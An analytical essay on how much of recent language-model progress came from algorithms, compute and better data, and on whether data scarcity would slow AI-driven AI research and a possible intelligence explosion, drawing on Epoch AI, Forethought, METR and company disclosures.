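Thousands of attempts are practical only when checking each one takes little time and few resources. If a software test takes one second, 1,000 attempts take about 17 minutes. If a medical trial takes six months, 1,000 trials in a row take 500 years, and running them at the same time would require 1,000 groups of patients. A world model could replace some of the trials, but only if there were enough real results to make it accurate.

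Other tasks have no clear test of success. A legal memo can be correct and still be useless to the client, and experts may disagree about which of two memos is better. Developers can use a model to grade attempts, but training then rewards whatever the grader scores highly, including confidently stated mistakes that it does not detect.

Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for roughly the best data that developers can easily get from experts or from things experts have built. Reinforcement learning can go above this ceiling because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and ask a model to recover them from the product. Forethought also suggests letting a model think longer and training it on the improved answers. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches in much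 the same way, but it could also use the result of every game to correct its mistakes.

The market for expert-written data suggests roughly where this approach stops working well. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says the industry earns billions of dollars a year and cites job advertisements from two of its companies, Mercor and Surge. The advertisements are for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to draft realistic securities filings, and management consultants to write market research. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI's Project Mercury paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. It also notes that Scale AI, another data company, has moved from crowdsourced work towards qualified experts.

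Developers would have little reason to pay for all this if their models could learn such work by themselves at a reasonable cost. But their spending doesn't show that learning without examples is impossible in these fields, because buying a few thousand demonstrations may be quicker than building a good verifier.

Besides providing examples to imitate, the experts write the rubrics for grading a model's attempts, and companies such as Mechanize turn real software into practice environments with built-in checks. A lawyer who writes a rubric for legal filings provides a way to tell a good filing from a bad one, without showing the model how to draft one. AlphaGo Zero didn't need experts for this because the rules of Go determine who wins.

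## How much of recent progress came from algorithms, compute and data?

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model on 33 trillion. By 2026 developers also had far more computing power and better methods, so the extra text may not explain most of the difference between the two models. If better methods explain most of it, a superhuman system might need less data than the growth in training sets suggests.

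### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If one model needs 10^25 operations to reach a certain score, and a year later another model needs half as many, progress that year was twofold. The measure includes anything that saves compute, even cleaner or better-chosen training text, so a review by Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress".

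The most direct method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Usually only a handful of models qualify, so one unusual model can change the line's slope a lot.

The alternative is to fit a formula to many models at once, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 tests. The scale allows for how hard each test is, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test. They then assumed that

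capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability gained from a given increase in compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same methods and data for models of several sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. With that number they could work out b for every other model, and among frontier models it rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can use such a rise to reach the same capability with less compute, and the annual saving is

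e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability sixfold each year, they would cut it 216-fold over three years. A capability that took 10^25 operations at the start would then take about 4.6 × 10^22. A developer that kept using 10^25 operations would get results that the old methods would need about 2.2 × 10^27 operations to match. The three-year reduction would be 27-fold at a threefold annual rate and 1,000-fold at a tenfold rate.

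The result depends heavily on k, which differs across the three generations of Llama. Using only Llama 2 gives fourfold progress a year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. A smaller k means that extra compute explains less of the improvement, so methods and data must account for more of it. Ho and colleagues put the full range for annual progress at 1-fold to 50-fold, where 1 would mean no progress.

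### Why the estimates differ

The best-known earlier estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that algorithms improved about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. The estimate is useful for that period but a poor guide to the present, because more than half of the 230 models it draws on used designs that developers have since abandoned, and it covers only pretraining. It also predates reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with ten times the training compute.

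*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, based on models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. It estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year.

Critics objected that this result depends on a few wasteful models. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and xAI's Grok 3 both used a lot of compute for their level of ability, and many people believe the developers were using it to compensate for weaker methods. Suppose good methods could reach some level of ability with 10^25 operations, but the first model to get there uses 5 × 10^25. If a rival reaches the same level a year later with 2 × 10^24, compute has fallen 25-fold, but only a factor of five came from better methods, and the other factor of five came from eliminating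 the first model's waste.

In an extreme case from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, in a year. The objection is weaker against the lower figure of 16, which is a median and so depends less on a few extreme lines. The 25-fold fall is still useful for estimating how soon others will match a new model, whether or not the first model was wasteful, but it isn't the rate at which methods improve.

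| Estimate | Period | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | to 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, all training | recent | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

Epoch AI calculated the range in the first row with updated data. The range in the third row accompanies its author's overall guess of 20 times a year. The last row is a personal guess by the review's author, who warns that it might change "depending on the day".

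All these estimates also rely on the models that companies happened to build, and the companies that can afford the most compute often have the best researchers and data as well. A formula that assumes everyone's methods are equally good at any given date can't separate the effects of these advantages. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the resulting error could be large in either direction. Epoch AI's author, who also worked on the threefold estimate, calls the argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

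### How much came from more compute?

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate these influences by relating models' scores on a broad exam-style test to their training compute, release date and developer. The sample was 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Improvements in methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024.

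Over the same period, however, the compute behind the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold. Scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, and the logarithm of 5,000 is more than four times that of 7.5. Mertens and colleagues therefore attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute.

Below the frontier, however, they found that the compute major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. Efficiency also varied within the same company. After adjusting for release date, a company's models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th to perform equally well.

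The 5,000-fold growth probably overstates the role of compute. The best model in the study's earliest period was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, although OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Starting from GPT-4 would have shown less growth in compute and less improvement to explain. The study also can't separate data from methods, so a developer with better training text would appear to have more efficient methods.

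### Methods that work better at larger scale

The threefold-a-year estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the individual inventions behind this gain. They took a small modern Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time. Each time, they measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

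Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Even including the switch to the Transformer from its main predecessor, the LSTM, the total gain was only a factor of 7.9. That is less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because the benefits of some improvements overlap.

Experiments with models of different sizes revealed most of the missing progress. An LSTM reads text in order and compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

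This happens when two designs have different exponents in their scaling laws. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−a) with the old design and C^(−a′) with the new one, where C is compute and a′ is larger than a. The factor by which the new design saves compute then grows in proportion to

C^(1 − a/a′)

If the exponent a is three-quarters of a′, every 10,000-fold increase in compute makes the saving ten times larger. If the exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for nearly all the smaller improvements.

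Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated three contributions:

| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times |
| Correcting the ratio of parameters to tokens, as Chinchilla did | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times |

Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,400-fold (the paper gives 3,360), or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 per cent of this gain. That leaves a factor of 6.5 of the original 22,000 unaccounted for, and better data is one of several possible explanations.

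The estimate of 352 relies on a long extrapolation, so a small error in either exponent would change it considerably. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, about 100,000 times less than the scale of the estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had credited the Transformer with only about 20 per cent of nine years' gains, and found no clear slowdown after it appeared. But a design whose advantage grows with scale would produce that pattern too, because developers kept adding compute.

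Steven Byrnes makes this point with a hypothetical in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026. Everyone switches to Transformers in 2018 and then keeps making them larger until 2025, changing nothing else. If the Transformer's advantage grew tenfold over those years, the usual measurement would show tenfold algorithmic progress after 2018, even though nobody had improved an algorithm in that time.

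Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the correct settings for it, better learning algorithms have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold a year, which would be about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects that the higher figure counts some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, finds that they sit idle more often and then fixes the problem, it could count the fix as algorithmic progress and also count the new chips as extra compute. Byrnes acknowledges that he has never trained a language model, while Amodei runs a company that trains them. But Byrnes's figure fits the small gains Gundlach and colleagues measured.

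Byrnes's estimate covers only the core learning algorithm. It leaves out reinforcement learning, better data and techniques for handling longer prompts, all of which Byrnes considers important.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models would show progress of about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but none when compared with ordinary Transformers, over which their advantage would stay constant at twofold.

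Companies may avoid most of this distortion by measuring more often. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that they compare each new model with the previous year's scaling curve. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a 2026 model takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, so the new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. If the company tested the 2026 methods with the 2025 amount of compute, 10^25 operations, the reduction might be a factor of 2.5. Growth in compute therefore inflates the annual figure only modestly in this example, far less than it inflates a comparison with the LSTMs of 2012.

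### How much of the progress was better data?

If compute efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek's 2024 model V3 would be about a million times as compute-efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds it hard to attribute that large a gain to algorithms alone, because the two networks don't look different enough. Its review suggests that part of the difference comes from gains that grow with scale, and much of the rest from better data.

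The review draws on an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that developers spend large sums on data and have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and synthetic data aimed at the skills they want their models to learn.

Distillation from a larger model can make these savings look very large. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation helps developers match existing models, but isn't enough by itself to surpass them.

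Data may also help explain why rivals catch up so quickly. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model within months while using less training compute, and Epoch AI thinks this is easier to explain if DeepSeek learned partly from other models' output. Anyone who can use a company's model can collect its answers, even if the company keeps its network design and training code secret. Rapid catching up therefore fits the view that much of the leader's advantage is in its data, but it doesn't prove it, because researchers also publish their methods and move between companies.

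Data can't be the whole explanation, however. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their analysis and still got sixfold a year.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the question directly. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations, such as the 2019 recipe with 2025 text, and gave the models ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

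With 10^19 operations per model, using the newer text improved results as much as multiplying compute by 12, and using the newer recipe as much as multiplying it by 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so better text helped an old recipe about as much as a new one. Together they were equivalent to about a 44-fold increase in compute over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is lower than most of the estimates based on existing models.

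The gain from data must have come from the quality of the text, because a model this small doesn't need much text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even the 2019 collection, which consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, held about 9 billion tokens. The later collections were more useful mainly because their developers chose better pages from a far larger supply, sometimes using a program trained to predict which text would improve a model's performance.

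Patel and Han give two reasons why their result might not hold for frontier models. First, a small model has little capacity, so every poor page takes the place of something more useful, while a large model can absorb mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Second, many improvements to the training recipe are meant to stop large runs from breaking down or to let a model use hundreds of thousands of chips, not to save compute in a small model. A test with 10^19 operations can't show the value of these improvements.

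Byrnes reaches a similar split for nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less than the approximately $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the drop could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code tuned to the hardware and 8 from better text. Better text contributes slightly more than better algorithms in this breakdown, but the factors are rough guesses chosen to fit the total.

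### What happens when the data stays the same?

Training can improve a lot even when the text is held fixed, which suggests that data doesn't explain nearly all of the progress. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants race to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight chips of the same type. The starting program in 2024 took 45 minutes, and by early 2025 the record was about three minutes. The faster programs also needed several times fewer tokens than the original 10 billion, so part of the gain was in sample efficiency.

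But a fifteenfold speed-up in less than a year is weaker evidence about frontier models than it appears. The contest measures time, so entrants can also gain by using their chips more efficiently. Byrnes mentions one record-setter who gained 9 per cent just by installing a newer version of the standard software. Such gains run out once the chips are busy nearly all the time. The model is also tiny, and entrants tune everything to one target on one dataset, so some of their changes may not help a model ten thousand times larger.

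The speedrun contest and Patel and Han's results are compatible, since both show that training recipes improved several-fold with the text held fixed. Patel and Han also varied the text, and at their scale this mattered more than the recipe. The choice of text also affects knowledge tests more than the speedrun. Training on more educational pages can raise a model's score on school science questions, but all speedrun models train on the same pages and are tested on predicting text from the same source.

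### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

Outside researchers have to guess how much compute the leading companies use. In late 2026, two of those companies released some of their own figures.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss, or log-perplexity, of the company's pretrained models from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on a sample of OpenAI's own code kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and 14 per cent a year after it.

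*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they came out almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Reinforcement learning is hard to classify as algorithms, compute or data because it is a method that uses compute to produce new training data.

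The acceleration may reflect OpenAI catching up after a delay, rather than beginning to make discoveries seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, when OpenAI solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and use computing power that it had been unable to put to work.

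The measurement is also uncertain. OpenAI says the sample of code was small. It changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the chart corrects for this. If the newer tokenizer fits more characters into each token, each token is harder to predict, and an uncorrected chart would understate the early progress. A model can also get better at predicting code because its developer put more code in the training mix. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes OpenAI had plotted the loss against training compute instead of dates. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

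Anthropic responded in December with its own loss curve. The curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

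Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The evidence given is that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That threshold is only about ten times the pretraining compute of DeepSeek's largest model. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

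Kaplan's statement seems to contradict Mertens and colleagues, who attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. Part of the explanation is timing, because their data ends in March 2025, and Epoch AI observes in its review that capabilities have since improved without much growth in training compute. Anthropic also says that outsiders usually overestimate how much compute it uses. Overestimating the compute behind a good model leads to underestimating the methods, so studies that rely on outside estimates may overstate compute's contribution. However, Anthropic is describing its own models, and it may be more efficient than its rivals.

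Neither company says how many tokens it trained on, how much of the text was synthetic or how often it repeated the same text. The limit on compute doesn't determine the number of tokens, because 10^26 operations could train a model with 200 billion active parameters on about 83 trillion tokens, or one with a trillion active parameters on about 17 trillion. The disclosures also don't separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. A large part of the algorithmic progress that Kaplan says has dominated could come from the kind of filtering that Patel and Han tested, or from the expert-written material that companies buy.

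### Saving compute and saving data

The compute needed for a given capability can fall without the data needed falling too. A developer can halve pretraining compute by halving either the number of parameters or the number of tokens. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, it falls 216-fold in three years. If that saving were split equally between parameters and tokens, the model would have about 15 times fewer parameters and need about 15 times fewer tokens. If it came entirely from using fewer parameters for each token, as with a mixture of experts, the model would need as many tokens as before.

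The Chinchilla correction, one of the two largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified, increased the demand for data because it called for smaller models trained on more text. It counts as algorithmic progress under the usual measure.

Switching to a method that saves data by using more compute, such as the ensembles that Kim and colleagues trained, would also count as a step backwards by the usual measure. Developers had little reason to work on sample efficiency while text was plentiful, so slow progress in the past doesn't show that faster progress is impossible.

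Better filtering reduces the number of tokens a model has to read. In Patel and Han's experiment, a 12-fold reduction in compute would mean about 3.5 times fewer tokens if split equally between parameters and tokens. But someone still has to collect a huge amount of text to filter, and people wrote most of it. The developer may therefore depend on more human writing even though the model's lifetime data falls.

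An Epoch AI researcher and colleagues once tried to divide past progress into gains from needing less data and gains from needing fewer parameters. Most of it seemed to come from needing less data, but the margins of error were very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. The experiments with fixed text are firmer evidence, and they show that small models can learn from several times less data. That is real progress, but it is tiny compared with the 165,000-fold gap between DeepSeek's training text and the language a person takes in while growing up. The rates of sixfold or tenfold a year are estimates of how fast the need for compute has fallen, and nobody has shown that the need for data has fallen nearly as fast.

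## Would a shortage of data hold back AI that improves AI?

Some argue that AI itself will speed up the slow progress on data. In their view, once AI systems can do AI research, they will find a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and developers will stop needing enormous datasets.

Tom Davidson examined this proposal for Forethought in September 2026 and divided it into three phases. First, developers keep scaling up present methods until AI matches people at AI research. A "software intelligence explosion" follows, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster while the amount of hardware stays about the same. Finally, the resulting systems learn the other jobs in the economy. Even if all this happens as Davidson expects, the development of the first generally superhuman system will have depended on models trained on trillions of tokens.

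### Can data-hungry AI do AI research?

Davidson thinks a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. The limited supply of good text already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs. The internet holds plenty of code but little record of research judgement, such as how an experienced scientist decides that an experiment isn't worth running. Reinforcement learning can teach new skills, but those skills seem to carry over only weakly to other tasks. If that doesn't change, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the job.

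Building those environments takes scarce experts. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company builds such environments for AI developers, gives the example of training models to resist hidden malicious instructions. Skilled attackers have to design the tasks, and few are available to hire.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel asks whether AI that learns inefficiently could solve the problem of inefficient learning, but leaves the answer to a later essay. Davidson's analysis suggests that it could. His second phase starts at "AI-human parity", when a company would make a year's worth of progress as quickly with only its AIs as with only its human researchers, working without any AI developed after 2020. AIs could reach parity while still learning inefficiently, because they are fast, numerous and have broad knowledge.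 They would be weak wherever examples are rare, and would have to compensate with constant testing and a lot of thinking. In practice, people would keep doing the parts of the work where examples are rare.

This reply is reasonable because a researcher who learns inefficiently can still recognise an algorithm that learns efficiently. The researcher can train two small models on the same text with different algorithms and see which has the lower loss.

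By late 2026, AI was already doing a good deal of AI research. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main estimate, reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

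The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the scores are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check that evidence.

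To double the overall rate of progress, researchers would have to become much more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both better methods and growth in training compute. If each had supplied half of past progress and compute kept growing at the same rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra settles on about ten times, because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

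Davidson had made a similar calculation in the other direction. He guessed that research labour would have increased about tenfold by the time AI reached parity with humans, and that this would roughly double overall progress. By that estimate, Anthropic was already near the pace he expects at the start of an explosion. But like Cotra, he assumes that labour and compute matter about equally, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

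These results answer part of Patel's question, because AI that learns inefficiently can evidently contribute a lot to AI research. They don't show that it has made AI more sample-efficient. The measurements come mostly from tasks with clear answers, for which developers can generate practice data. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results, but it doesn't have to decide what was worth studying. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates on this test rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to around the maximum fifteen months later.

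A reader's comment on Davidson's analysis concerns that decision. As a field advances, researchers must keep revising their sense of which ideas are promising, from only a few examples of the newest work. An AI that needs many examples would always be judging by out-of-date standards. The commenter therefore thinks there is a good chance that a software explosion can't begin until AI learns about as efficiently as people do.

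### Why improvement might get harder

Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to limit an intelligence explosion. He argues that software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so it doesn't depend on growing datasets. Nobody has measured a steady fall in the need for data, so that part of his argument goes beyond the evidence. A simpler reason for the same conclusion is that a developer with fixed hardware couldn't train on ever more tokens anyway, because each extra token takes more compute. Researchers can also reuse the same text across experiments.

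Forethought considers data quality a bigger problem. Developers have so far raised quality mainly by extracting what people already know, which works only up to the human level. An AI that already matches the best engineers can't get better by copying them.

Above the ceiling, AI would have to make its own examples, by thinking for longer or by solving hard tasks with checkable answers. Progress wouldn't stop, because AI can do this, but it takes a lot of compute when compute is scarce. Davidson adds that developers have been getting close to the ceiling in many fields. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the ceiling probably has little effect.

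Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it in different ways. If an AI invented a replacement, no comparable body of material would exist, so the AI might match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on the ones it invented. Davidson calls this the "paradigm tax".

Adding a write-up of the new method to the next training set would not help much, because models learn little from a few documents. Davidson compares a new method to general relativity, which physicists understand far better now than Einstein did in 1917. The AI could generate millions of worked examples, but this would take compute, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. A company could also avoid unfamiliar methods, but it would then miss some of the best improvements.

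The size of this tax depends on how well models learn from a prompt. The best models already learn the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 as quickly as people do, so an AI could probably start using a new method soon after reading about it. Knowing when the method will fail, or how to improve it, takes deep experience, which those games don't test. But human researchers also lack deep experience with a brand-new method, and thousands of copies of an AI could practise with it at the same time.

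### Would progress still accelerate?

Davidson concludes that these problems would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. In his example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage of data makes each step 50 per cent longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months. The total rises from five months to seven and a half, but the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

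This works if the handicap is the same at every step. Suppose that each step would otherwise take a fraction q of the time of the previous one, and that the handicap is g times as large at each step as at the one before. Progress then keeps accelerating only if

q × g < 1

In Davidson's example, q is a quarter, so the handicap would have to grow fourfold at each step to stop the acceleration. If q were 0.8, growth of 25 per cent a step would be enough. The argument is therefore more robust the more sharply progress would otherwise accelerate.

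The handicap could plausibly grow, because fewer and fewer people could judge the AI's examples and each new method would take research further from anything people had written about. It could also shrink, because the paradigm tax disappears once AI learns as efficiently as people. Davidson also describes a version in which passing the ceiling helps. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it nears the ceiling, that difficulty has already slowed progress a little each year, and the slowing would end once AI had passed the ceiling. He thinks a single slowdown at the ceiling is more likely.

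A more serious difficulty lies in how researchers estimate whether progress would accelerate at all. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, make this depend on whether the returns to software research are greater than one. A common estimate of these returns is

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is 1.5, each doubling of research inputs doubles efficiency one and a half times. When r is above one, each improvement makes AI researchers productive enough to find the next one sooner. When r is below one, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI's ability to find them.

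A handicap that raises the effort needed for every improvement by the same percentage leaves r unchanged. But the numerator of r, growth in efficiency, is based on years when developers could still improve their data by drawing on people. In Patel and Han's experiments with small models, better text accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that r was 1.5 on past trends, and that above the human-quality ceiling the same growth in research improves data only half as fast. Efficiency would then grow two-thirds as fast, r would fall to one, and the acceleration would stop. The 1.5 and the halving are invented, but a lasting fall in the returns from better data could clearly stop the acceleration, while a one-off delay can't. Davidson says that forecasts of an explosion, including his own, have been too aggressive if data will be much harder to improve than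 it is now.

A shortage of compute creates a similar problem for methods that work better at larger scale. With fixed hardware, a new method wouldn't gain the extra advantage that the Transformer gained as training runs grew. In September, Davidson suggested that progress might be only half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r and could very plausibly prevent an explosion.

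In November, Davidson judged the effect small, because companies probably measure progress often enough to avoid most of the distortion. The figures in his invented example would lower r by about a quarter. An r of 1.5 would fall to about 1.1 and stay above the threshold of one, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. Whether the effect can be ignored therefore depends on how far r now exceeds one. Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements needed to work that out.

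Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises a related worry about automated researchers with small experiment budgets. If a method helps only in very large training runs, small experiments could lead them to discard it.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell what METR learned about the company's supply of data.

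### Do learning algorithms transfer between fields?

If AI researchers find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people, it could be a much stronger form of in-context learning, which Davidson thinks would require models to carry forward "thoughts" in an internal code instead of words. It could also be a way of turning a little real data into a lot of useful synthetic data. Or it could be a better way of training from scratch, though Davidson is unsure whether that will ever match people's efficiency.

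AI researchers would have developed any such technique mostly on digital tasks. Davidson expects it to work elsewhere too, because learning algorithms transfer between fields much better than trained networks do. For example, AlphaZero's algorithm can learn both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The Transformer design likewise works for text, images, sound and robot control.

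These examples show that learning algorithms can transfer, but they give less reason to think that sample efficiency transfers with them. AlphaZero's games all have exact rules and a definite result, and DeepMind had to add human games and a league of rivals to get good results in StarCraft. The Vision Transformer overtook networks designed for images, but only after training on far more pictures. Its ability to profit from large datasets carried over from text. EMPA, by contrast, learned video games about as efficiently as people, but only games that its built-in language could describe. So far, the human brain is the only known learner that is both very general and very sample-efficient.

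Davidson puts a lot of weight on that case. Evolution shaped humans' ability to learn for hunting on the savannah, but the same ability also works for abstract mathematics and modern jobs. AI companies could deliberately look for techniques that transfer this well. They could develop a technique on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, such as *World of Warcraft* or specialised accounting software, and keep it only if it works on both.

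This procedure seems sensible, but it can select only for abilities that the test tasks require. Most digital tasks give feedback quickly and let the learner start again after a mistake. A technique could succeed on all of them and still do badly at work where feedback takes a year and a mistake loses a customer. Davidson expects companies to include a few real-world tasks, and they would have to rely on those to find out whether the technique can handle such work.

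### Four months of recordings

Even an efficient learner needs some examples of each job. Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in every job could record their screens and wear video cameras for four months. That would provide about 333 years of experience per job, which he rounds to 300. This is about eight 40-year careers, or roughly 690,000 hours at 40 hours a week.

Current methods would need more data than that, since even millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for robots. The plan therefore works only if the better learning algorithm already exists.

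The recordings would also cover many people but only a short time. Recordings made from February to May would not show anyone closing the accounts for the year, or whether a new employee was still doing well two years later. Written records could fill some of these gaps. For skills specific to a single role, Davidson expects AI to learn more slowly, by shadowing the one person who does the job.

A bigger uncertainty is whether employers would share the data, since an AI trained on it might end up working for their competitors. Davidson gives the example of three companies in the sandwich industry, each making a profit of $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each if shared equally. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company controls something scarce and captures $4 of that $5. Each company would rather be the one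 that holds out, so the deal may collapse and leave each with $1.

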